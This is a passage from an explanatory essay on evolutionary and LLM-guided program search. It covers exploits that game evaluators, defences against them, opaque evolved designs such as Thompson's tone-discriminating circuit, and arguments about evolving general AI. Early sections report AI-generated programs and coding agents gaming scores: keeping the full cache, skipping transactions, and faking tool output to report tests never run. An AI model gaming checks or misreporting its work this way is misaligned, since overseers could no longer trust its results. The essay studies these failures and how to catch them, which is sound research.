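|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data broadcasts | no data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data broadcasts | false transfer prices | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
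| Packing circles | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The rates range from zero to 18%, and differences between the evaluators explain much of this variation. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check the output itself, for instance by confirming that every point lies inside the triangle. The rates may also depend on the language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs instead of GPT-5 mini, all 118 winning transaction schedulers placed every transaction. Five tasks are too few for a general estimate, but they show that a faulty evaluator can affect from a few percent to nearly a fifth of runs.

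A few missing characters can be enough to produce a high score that defeats the purpose. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved rules for reducing a language model's memory use. While the model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. The evolved rules, called eviction policies, discard most of these entries, and the score measures how well the model still handles tasks that depend on the long prompt.

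Two of the evolved policies scored 95.6, about the same as the model with its full cache. They ranked the entries by importance, but the instruction to keep only the top of the list was incomplete, so they kept everything. After Poudel and colleagues repaired the instruction, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The comparison isn't exact, because the repaired policies had to discard 88% of the cache rather than the 83% the original task required, but both clearly fell far short of the full cache once they had to discard entries.

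In a longer run, a program with the same omission replaced one that worked. After 1,073 iterations, the leading program discarded the required share of the cache and scored about 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had overtaken it with a score of about 95.6. The language model may have made a copying error, but selection uses only the score, so a deliberate trick would have had the same effect.

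An exploit can also defeat a test designed to catch false reports. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes coding agents that wrote text resembling the output of a tool they had never called, so an agent could report the result of a test it hadn't run. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents without this fault. Their software inserted a marker whenever an agent really used a tool, and the evaluator counted a false report if the marker appeared in the language model's own text. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding false reports. Only those that made none could earn up to one more, for using tools in every call to the model.

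One agent scored 1.67 and reduced the problem, but another scored highly without solving it. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from agents that were modifying themselves, and found that the agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible. Hiding the evaluator can therefore help, but the evaluator still rewards any exploit that a search finds by trial and error.

### Why selection amplifies a rare exploit

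An exploit can be very rare among new candidates and still determine the result. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 contains an exploit that outscores every valid program. A run of 200 proposals has a 2% chance of producing one, but 40 such runs together have a 55% chance. If the researchers report the best program from all 40 runs, a single exploit is enough to become their result. In the model with normal noise, a larger search finds a better winner on average, even though the score overstates its quality. When an exploit is available, a larger search can make a worthless winner more likely.

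On the transaction scheduler, for example, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the program that placed three transactions. At that rate, researchers would see it in 5% of experiments with one run, 14% of those with three and 87% of those with 40. Oved and colleagues consider this a reason to do more runs, because the extra runs expose the evaluator's flaw. That is right if someone inspects the winning program, but otherwise the extra runs only make a false result more likely.

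Within a run, selection also spreads the exploit through the population as quickly as it would any other high-scoring candidate. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. A language model can speed this up, because its prompt contains earlier high-scoring programs to build on. Much of the remaining search then goes into variants of a useless program.

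A better search method also raises the risk, since it finds high scores of every kind more easily. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. Using a stronger language model to write the variations could lower or raise the risk. Poudel and colleagues recommend models that reason before they answer, because these are more likely to follow instructions about which code to leave alone, which should reduce accidental exploits. But a model that is better at analyzing the evaluator could also find subtler exploits, and their experiments didn't test which effect is larger.

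### What the defences catch

*Held-out data*, meaning test cases that the search never used, expose candidates that were lucky or that fit the original cases too closely. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends varied test cases during the search as well. One of the paper's tasks was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any time, and the results got worse when the researchers scored programs on only one pattern of availability. But held-out data don't expose an exploit that works on all data. A cache policy that keeps everything does well on any text, and a scheduler that skips most transactions finishes early on any workload. Held-out data also lose their value if researchers keep using them to choose between candidates, because the data then become part of the selection.

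*Re-execution*, or running a winning program again, catches lucky scores and some kinds of tampering. Rerunning with a clean copy of the target files would have exposed the program that had deleted them. Re-execution is practical if researchers use it only when a candidate would beat the best valid one so far. Oved and colleagues needed about six repeats per run this way, instead of 200. But re-execution doesn't catch a faulty calculation that gives the same wrong answer each time. The evaluator for data broadcasts calculated costs from prices that the program itself supplied, so plans with false prices looked just as cheap the second time. Oved and colleagues found them only by comparing those prices with the real network.

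A *coverage check* tests whether the program has done the whole job, for example by counting the transactions in a schedule. This catches both the scheduler and the cache policy. Poudel and colleagues now treat a policy that keeps the wrong number of entries as invalid and give it no score. This is better than subtracting points, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. However, someone has to think of each condition and write a check for it. Cheng and colleagues argue that research on computer systems suits automated search partly because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking whether a load balancer schedules all its tasks. Yet the transaction task, which comes from a benchmark by the same research group, lacked such a check.

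Cheng and colleagues also recommend *restricting edits*, so that the search can change only part of a program. The software has to enforce the restriction. In Poudel and colleagues' longer run, the code that selects cache entries was marked off limits in comments, but OpenEvolve accepted edits to it, and its standard prompt to the language model didn't include the limits. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would reject such edits. This would have stopped the exploit in that run, but not the scheduling exploit, because the evolved program was supposed to choose the schedule and restricting edits doesn't make the evaluator's score more accurate.

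*Human review* can catch failures that nobody anticipated. Krcah discovered the somersaulting poles by watching them, and researchers noticed the missing target files after inspecting programs with perfect scores. In a geophysics project, an expert rejected high-scoring maps of underground rock, judging that no experienced person could take them for a solution. But reviewers tend to look hardest at results that seem too good. They would be suspicious of a fivefold improvement but could easily have accepted OpenEvolve's 13% as an ordinary advance.

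After researchers fix one exploit, the next search may find another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the first results put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search found results that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Researchers working on GenProg closed the loopholes one by one and eventually got working repairs. Repeated correction is practical when people can recognise a wrong answer and each search takes little compute. It is much harder for a task like "be generally intelligent", for which nobody can write a complete set of checks.

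### Do evolution strategies game rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone to gaming than reinforcement learning. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer briefly. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any other three-character string would have earned the same reward.

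Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, which can include a penalty for shifting the model's answer probabilities away from the original model's. With a low penalty or none, GRPO models sometimes gamed the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. A higher penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies had no such penalty and never produced the symbols. They earned similar average rewards, 0.889 and 0.919 in two settings, compared with 0.867 to 0.911 for GRPO. The GRPO averages exclude the models that gamed the reward.

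They offer two explanations. GRPO chooses randomly at every token, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward, and training then makes that symbol more likely. Evolution strategies instead reward changes that work well on average across many noisy copies of the model. An exploit that needs very particular weights would fail in most copies and contribute little to the update, just as a peak much narrower than the noise hardly affects the smoothed score.

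Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either directly. It is also narrow, with one model, one reward and four runs per setting. Even if evolution strategies gamed this reward in 31% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no gaming in eight runs. Averaging over noisy copies also protects only against fragile exploits. If a model gave a short, wrong answer to every question, nearly all its noisy copies could still earn a high reward, and evolution strategies would then favour it as readily as a model that answered correctly.

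## Opaque designs: solutions that work for reasons nobody knows

Understanding how a design works makes it easier to judge whether its high score is genuine, but evolved designs are often hard to understand even when they do exactly what engineers wanted. Some are *tangled*, with so many parts affecting each other that nobody can follow them. Some have a *hidden dependence* on a feature of their surroundings that the engineers left out of their model. Others are *unexplained*, meaning that people can read the design and confirm that it works without knowing why it succeeds where similar ones fail. An example is the arrangement of 593 spheres that AlphaEvolve found in 11 dimensions. A computer can check that no two spheres overlap, but the list of coordinates doesn't explain why so many fit.

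### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that was both tangled and dependent on its surroundings. Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by changing bits in memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells, and 1,800 bits determined what the cells in that corner did and how they connected.

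The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task impossible.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm with a population of 50 that always kept its best member. He tested every candidate on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. Earlier experiments had failed because they recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

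| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | low for 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | correct, apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | correct |

The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connections that could influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

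The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. He also moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

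A later study, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, reports that performance also got worse on a second chip of the same type. It also explains that the unconnected cells mattered because they lay on or next to the paths of signals whose exact delays were important. But how the circuit measured time remained unknown. Nothing in the circuit appeared to change while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high.

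Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this behaviour. The best guess was that a stray electrical charge built up slowly somewhere in the original chip. The circuit therefore did depend on its surroundings, although moving it or changing the temperature mostly weakened its performance rather than destroying it.

### A radio and an antenna

An evolved circuit can also have hidden dependences on things outside the chip. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly varying signal, on a board of transistors with switchable connections. Some of the successful circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers, using the board's wiring as an aerial, and amplified them instead of generating their own signal. Such a circuit would pass every test in that laboratory but fail as soon as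 someone switched the computers off. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell also found it difficult to explain many of the circuits that followed the rules.

NASA's evolved antenna, by contrast, was dependable. It looked like a badly bent paper clip and flew on the small satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission in 2006. No engineer chose the angles of its bends. But physicists know the laws that govern antennas, so the designers could calculate how strongly it would transmit in each direction and measure the actual strength before launch. The design was unexplained, but it was not tangled and had no important hidden dependence.

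Some evolved designs look familiar. Jason Lohn, who worked on the evolved antenna, told Salon that evolutionary algorithms had several times produced designs that people had already patented.

### Why selection doesn't produce tidy parts by itself

Human designers divide a machine into modules and limit how the modules affect each other so they can predict what the whole machine will do. Evolutionary search only needs to measure what the whole machine does, so a fitness function that scores only the output doesn't reward modularity.

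Tangled designs are also far more numerous than modular ones. Suppose a circuit does two jobs with ten cells each, and 40 wires join random pairs of cells. The chance that no wire runs between the two groups is (9/19)^40, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Selection removes a wire between the groups if the wire lowers the score, but not if it makes no difference or if another wire cancels its effect. Thompson calls his circuit's lack of modules unsurprising because nothing in the encoding favoured them.

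In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved modular circuits by repeatedly switching the goal. The circuits were built from simple logic gates and took four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to output 1 if X differed from Y *and* Z differed from W. The other replaced "and" with "or". When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits evolved one module for each comparison and a third part that combined the results, so a few mutations were enough to adapt them to the other goal. With a fixed goal, the circuits usually had no such modules. The method works because the two goals share subproblems, and an engineer has to choose goals that do.

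Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved neural networks by selecting for few connections as well as for good performance. These networks became more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and adapted faster to new tasks. A penalty on connections puts networks with useless ones at a small disadvantage, so selection removes connections between modules unless they improve performance enough to outweigh the penalty.

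In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that the same cost also leads to hierarchy, in which modules combine the results of smaller ones. Without the cost, networks didn't become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

These experiments used small networks and tasks that divide naturally into parts. On a task that doesn't divide, penalizing connections would probably produce a sparse network instead of a modular one. The penalty also wouldn't prevent every hidden dependence, since Thompson's circuit depended on cells that weren't wired to it.

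### Networks trained by gradient descent are tangled too

Gradient descent also adjusts a network only to improve its output, so there is no obvious reason to expect tidier designs from it than from evolution. In one comparison, the evolved network was much tidier than the one trained by gradient descent. Each image on Picbreeder, the website where people bred pictures, comes from a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Researchers can therefore draw the activity of every neuron as an image and see how the network builds the picture.

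In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley converted the network behind the Picbreeder Skull into standard layers. They then trained a second network with the same layers but random starting weights to produce the same picture, and the two skulls look identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight of the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any weight of the copy produced only meaningless distortions. The researchers call the copy's structure *fractured*, because it handles one regularity in several places, and *entangled*, because it mixes up features that should be independent. They attribute the difference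 to the order in which evolution discovered these features, since the Skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

This doesn't show that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent. The target picture came from the evolved network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, and people had selected the Skull's ancestors, perhaps partly because they like symmetry. When Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks directly toward Picbreeder images, the successful networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Aiming at a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

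It is also unclear whether people have to make the selections. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human users. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. Most changes to its weights still produced a skull, but no single weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth.

Gradient descent can produce tidier networks when combined with some kinds of pruning. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a network by gradient descent and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical internal patterns. Three standard weight-pruning methods had no such effect at the same size, and the benefit declined quickly if the network had too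 many or too few layers.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and trained the first to make that activity easy to compress. The internal patterns became more regular. On a modular arithmetic problem, the fastest version of the method took about a twelfth as many training steps before the network could solve examples it had not seen.

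Internal tidiness can matter even when two networks give the same outputs. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on only part of a picture and checked whether the rest survived. Picbreeder networks forgot substantially less than gradient-trained copies, provided the changes suited their existing structure. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original comparison and the work on compression, so much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. All the comparisons with Picbreeder networks use small networks that each draw a single image, and it is unclear how far the results apply to large language models.

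### Reading evolved programs

LLM-guided program evolution produces source code, often with comments and meaningful variable names, so people can at least try to read it. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari evolved programs for dividing a mobile network's capacity and tested how much they could learn from reading the code.

One of their programs had 98 lines. It kept a running average of signal quality, made up of 30% of the latest reading and 70% of the previous average. If the average fell below 6.5 and at least two of the last three readings were below 6, it gave up most of the capacity reserved for that service. Suppose the quality drops from 15 to 5 and stays there. The average after k readings is then:

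5 + 10 × 0.7^k

This is 6.68 after five readings and 6.18 after six, so the program should release the capacity on the sixth. It did.

A second program never released any capacity because one line at every step overwrote the decision to release it. The program's low score indicated a fault but not its cause. A third program made a fivefold overestimate of how much data a good connection could carry. Correcting one number raised its worst score from 0.32 to 0.73, though this was measured on the same test cases that the search had used.

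Readable code can still depend on a hidden assumption. The 98-line program assumed a fixed relation between signal quality and data rate. When Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari made the simulated connection 10% less efficient than the program assumed, the share of missed service targets rose from 2.4% to 79.9%. They could see the assumption in the code, and a one-line change cut the share to 2.2%.

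The readable program performed almost as well as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. On real equipment, it delivered 229 megabits per second to ordinary traffic during a loss of signal, compared with 236 for the network. But this is a single case study, in which experts inspected short programs that their own system had produced. It doesn't show how well an outsider would understand the files of several hundred lines that AlphaEvolve can evolve. Code that calls a neural network also inherits that network's opacity.

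### What testing can establish

Engineers can measure how reliable a design is without understanding it. If a design fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After 1,000 passes in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million passes in a row.

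Rare faults are therefore easy to miss. Thompson's circuit still produced occasional spikes at generation 3,500, when its output otherwise looked perfect. Later, he held the outputs of apparently unneeded cells constant. His tests were longer than those he had used during evolution, but they still missed the small effects of some of these changes, which became noticeable only when combined.

The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A million passes at 31 °C would be little evidence that Thompson's circuit works at 43 °C. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at various temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. This should remove many hidden dependencies, but only on conditions that someone thought to vary. For example, Bird and Layzell's radio could have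 passed on all ten chips if the same computers had been running nearby.

Even a partial understanding of a design can support conclusions that tests alone cannot. A circuit with feedback loops may run correctly for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, which no short test would reveal. According to *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, this is highly unlikely for Thompson's circuit, because its logic gates return to the same fixed state every time the input goes high. The investigators could establish this without knowing how the circuit measured time.

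Such limits are much harder to set for a system meant to handle any task. Success on one task predicts success on a similar one only if the system does both in the same way, and you may not be able to tell from its outputs whether it does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* gives an example from GPT-3, an early large language model. When asked for a total, it was right in all three trials with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but wrong in all three with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 answered correctly with every kind of object, but that doesn't show whether it had learned one general way of adding or just more special cases.

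## Does natural evolution show that general AI can be evolved?

Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding it or testing it on most of the tasks people now perform. If this process could produce general intelligence, perhaps engineers can too, either by evolving it in a computer or by some better method. The roboticist Hans Moravec has made this argument since 1976. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people built aircraft. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

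Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of this reasoning. Both begin with the same premises:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for evolutionary processes.

The *argument from problem difficulty* adds the premise that anything not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably manage it before long. This argument does not depend on a particular method. The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* instead adds the premise that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Running genetic algorithms on those computers should then produce human-level AI.

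Other technologies give the engineering premise some support. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for people, who can use theory and plan ahead. But evolution has built things that engineers cannot, such as a cell that copies itself from simple nutrients. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Anyone who thinks engineers can solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution doesn't need the argument.

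### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved doesn't support the premise that it wasn't hard to evolve, because intelligent creatures can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. This bias is an *observation selection effect*. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the sonar of bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't.

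Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, evolving intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. If the universe is large enough, civilisations exist under both hypotheses, and each finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

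Whether our existence favours the first hypothesis depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this setup and discover you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, your *reference class*. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Being in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

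Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it puts 100 times as many people in your position. Learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

Suppose there are a trillion planets with life, and intelligence evolves on either one in ten of them or one in a billion. There are then either 100 billion civilisations or 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with civilisations as the reference class, we are certain to find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved in either case, so this observation is not evidence for either hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it raises the odds that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets rather than one in a billion by a factor of 100 million, the ratio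 between the two numbers of civilisations.

SIA thus supports the evolutionary argument very strongly, but almost regardless of any facts about evolution. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made their hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, a believer in SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on the easy one. SIA also implies that anyone who gives a positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept these results, but for everyone else, SIA is a poor basis for a forecast about AI.

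Even SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence appeared quickly on every planet with life, few civilisations would, like ours, be on a planet 4.5 billion years old and see no sign of others.

### Octopuses, crows and the worm they came from

Someone who uses SSA can still learn from the details of evolution on Earth. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors took every step needed for human intelligence, so abilities that evolved in other lineages are better evidence.

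The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

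These cases make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from early nervous systems to crow-like intelligence. Shulman lists three possibilities that remain:

- From that level, human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve.
- There is a very unlikely step between crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and humans.
- The worm-like ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, and the selection effect hides how lucky that was.

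If the common ancestor of octopuses and crows happened to have rare traits that made intelligence easier to evolve, both lineages inherited them, and the two aren't independent evidence that it evolves easily. Eyes have a similar history. They evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once.

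Human-level intelligence has also appeared only once, as far as anyone knows. This may be because a late step in its evolution was very unlikely, or because the first species to reach it stops others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and already fill the niche of dominant tool user. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) call the second possibility "pulling up the ladder" in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They also note that nearly every ability that seems necessary for human technology, including tool use, abstraction and social learning, exists in some form in other species.

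An innovation can also look unique because other examples of it have died out. The capture of a photosynthetic bacterium that led to the chloroplasts of algae and plants long seemed to be the only event of its kind. Biologists then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired a photosynthetic structure from a different bacterial lineage about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. Mills and colleagues argue that if these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today could tell that such a capture had happened more than once.

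### What the timing says about luck

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from timing that intelligence is rare. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and by current estimates the oceans will last a little over a billion years more, so intelligence took about 80% of the time available. If it typically evolved much faster than that, Carter reasoned, we would probably find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a planet, since one depends on biology and the other on the Sun. The remaining possibility is that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet lasts, and we are on one of the few planets where it evolved in time.

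Carter's model divides the path to intelligence into steps. A step is *hard* if it would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Suppose there are n hard steps that must happen in order, and step i happens at a constant low rate λ_i. The chance of completing all of them within time t is then about:

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_n × tⁿ / n!

Among planets where all n hard steps happen before the habitable period ends, the share that finish within the first fraction x of that period is xⁿ. The rates of the steps cancel, so the timing depends on how many hard steps there are and not on how hard each one is.

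The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the successes. In those cases, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years each take about 20% to 30% of the hour, because any longer would leave too little time for the rest.

On average, the last step comes at n/(n + 1) of the available time, as *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) derives. For different numbers of hard steps, the model gives:

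| Hard steps | Average arrival of intelligence | Chance of arriving within the first 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the habitable period | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |

Our arrival at about 80% is therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps, but it is strong evidence against dozens. Shulman and Bostrom use the model to argue that at most one hard step is likely since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. If there were five hard steps and the last came with humans, the other four would fall at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those four fell within the last 6 million years is about 0.5%.

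This is useful to engineers because it limits which steps could have depended on luck. The origin of life and of complex cells may have been hard steps, but a programmer doesn't have to repeat them. Still, a single hard step in the evolution of brains could have been arbitrarily improbable without changing the timing we observe.

The model also doesn't account for one kind of bad luck. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over, and most designs can't evolve into human-level brains. Nearly every planet would then fail to produce human-level intelligence, while the few that succeeded would do so in an ordinary amount of time. So the worm-like ancestor could have been extremely lucky, and the timing would give no evidence of it.

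Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The candidates they consider are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each of these may have been likely once conditions on the Earth's surface allowed it. Animals, for example, may have had to wait for enough oxygen in the air. Intelligence would then have arrived late because the planet changed slowly, and Carter could not infer from its late arrival that it is rare. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, the premise that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve is much more plausible.

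The post *Computation complexity of AGI design* takes the opposite view, conjecturing that the work needed to find a highly intelligent program grows exponentially with the program's length, so evolution could have succeeded only by luck. In this account, a "hard module" appeared by chance in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and ordinary selection then quickly adapted the rest of the brain to it. The timing allows one such step. But the conjecture is unproven, and as commenters on the post objected, a problem can be intractable at large sizes and still be manageable at the size of a human mind. Engineers also need only an adequate program, not the best or shortest one.

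Without SIA, the evidence makes some forms of extreme luck unlikely, especially a long series of improbable steps or any great obstacle between simple brains and crow-like ones. There could still have been a single great obstacle before simple brains evolved or after crow-like ones did.

### How much computation evolution performed

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the requirement by counting neurons, assuming that a fitness function for intelligence would have to simulate brains. They multiply 10^19 insects by 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, to get 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any time. This is probably too high, since *How many neurons are there?* (2018) gives an estimate of 10^23 to 10^24.

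A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second of simulated time (1,000 FLOPS). Models that treat groups of neurons together might take a thousand times less, or 1 FLOPS per neuron, while the most detailed ones take about 10^10. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life:

10^25 neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOPS

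10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOPS × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOPS

Shulman and Bostrom print the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure is right, but their own factors put the lower one at 10^34, a thousand times the printed value. The correction supports their conclusion that even a century of progress at the usual rate, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, wouldn't close the gap from the fastest computer of the time, which ran at 10^16 FLOPS. A century at that rate gives about 15 factors of ten, which would just reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years.

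The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that summarised the report, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system did as much computation as a nematode worm's, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at once. With 10^4 FLOPS per worm and 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is:

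10^16 × 10^4 × 10^21 = 10^41 FLOP

A computer running at 10^34 FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower figure is close to Cotra's. Both estimates assume about 10^25 operations per second for all the animals alive at one time. Cotra used several methods to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. This "evolution anchor" gave the highest requirement, and she gave it a weight of only 10%.

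Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times the computation used in the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep these figures secret, so larger runs may exist. Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. But much of the growth comes from higher spending, which can't keep multiplying for two decades.

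In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected later criticisms of Cotra's figure, including a correction for the observation selection effect. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life, repeating Earth's history once would probably fail, and engineers should expect to need about a million attempts. That would raise Cotra's figure from 10^41 to 10^47. The largest correction of this kind that Ahuja and Schmidt report, from the researcher Ege Erdil, is the same size. Nothing in the biological evidence limits the correction to a factor of a million. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, no conceivable computer could run enough attempts.

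| Estimate | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons (corrected) | 3 × 10^41 |
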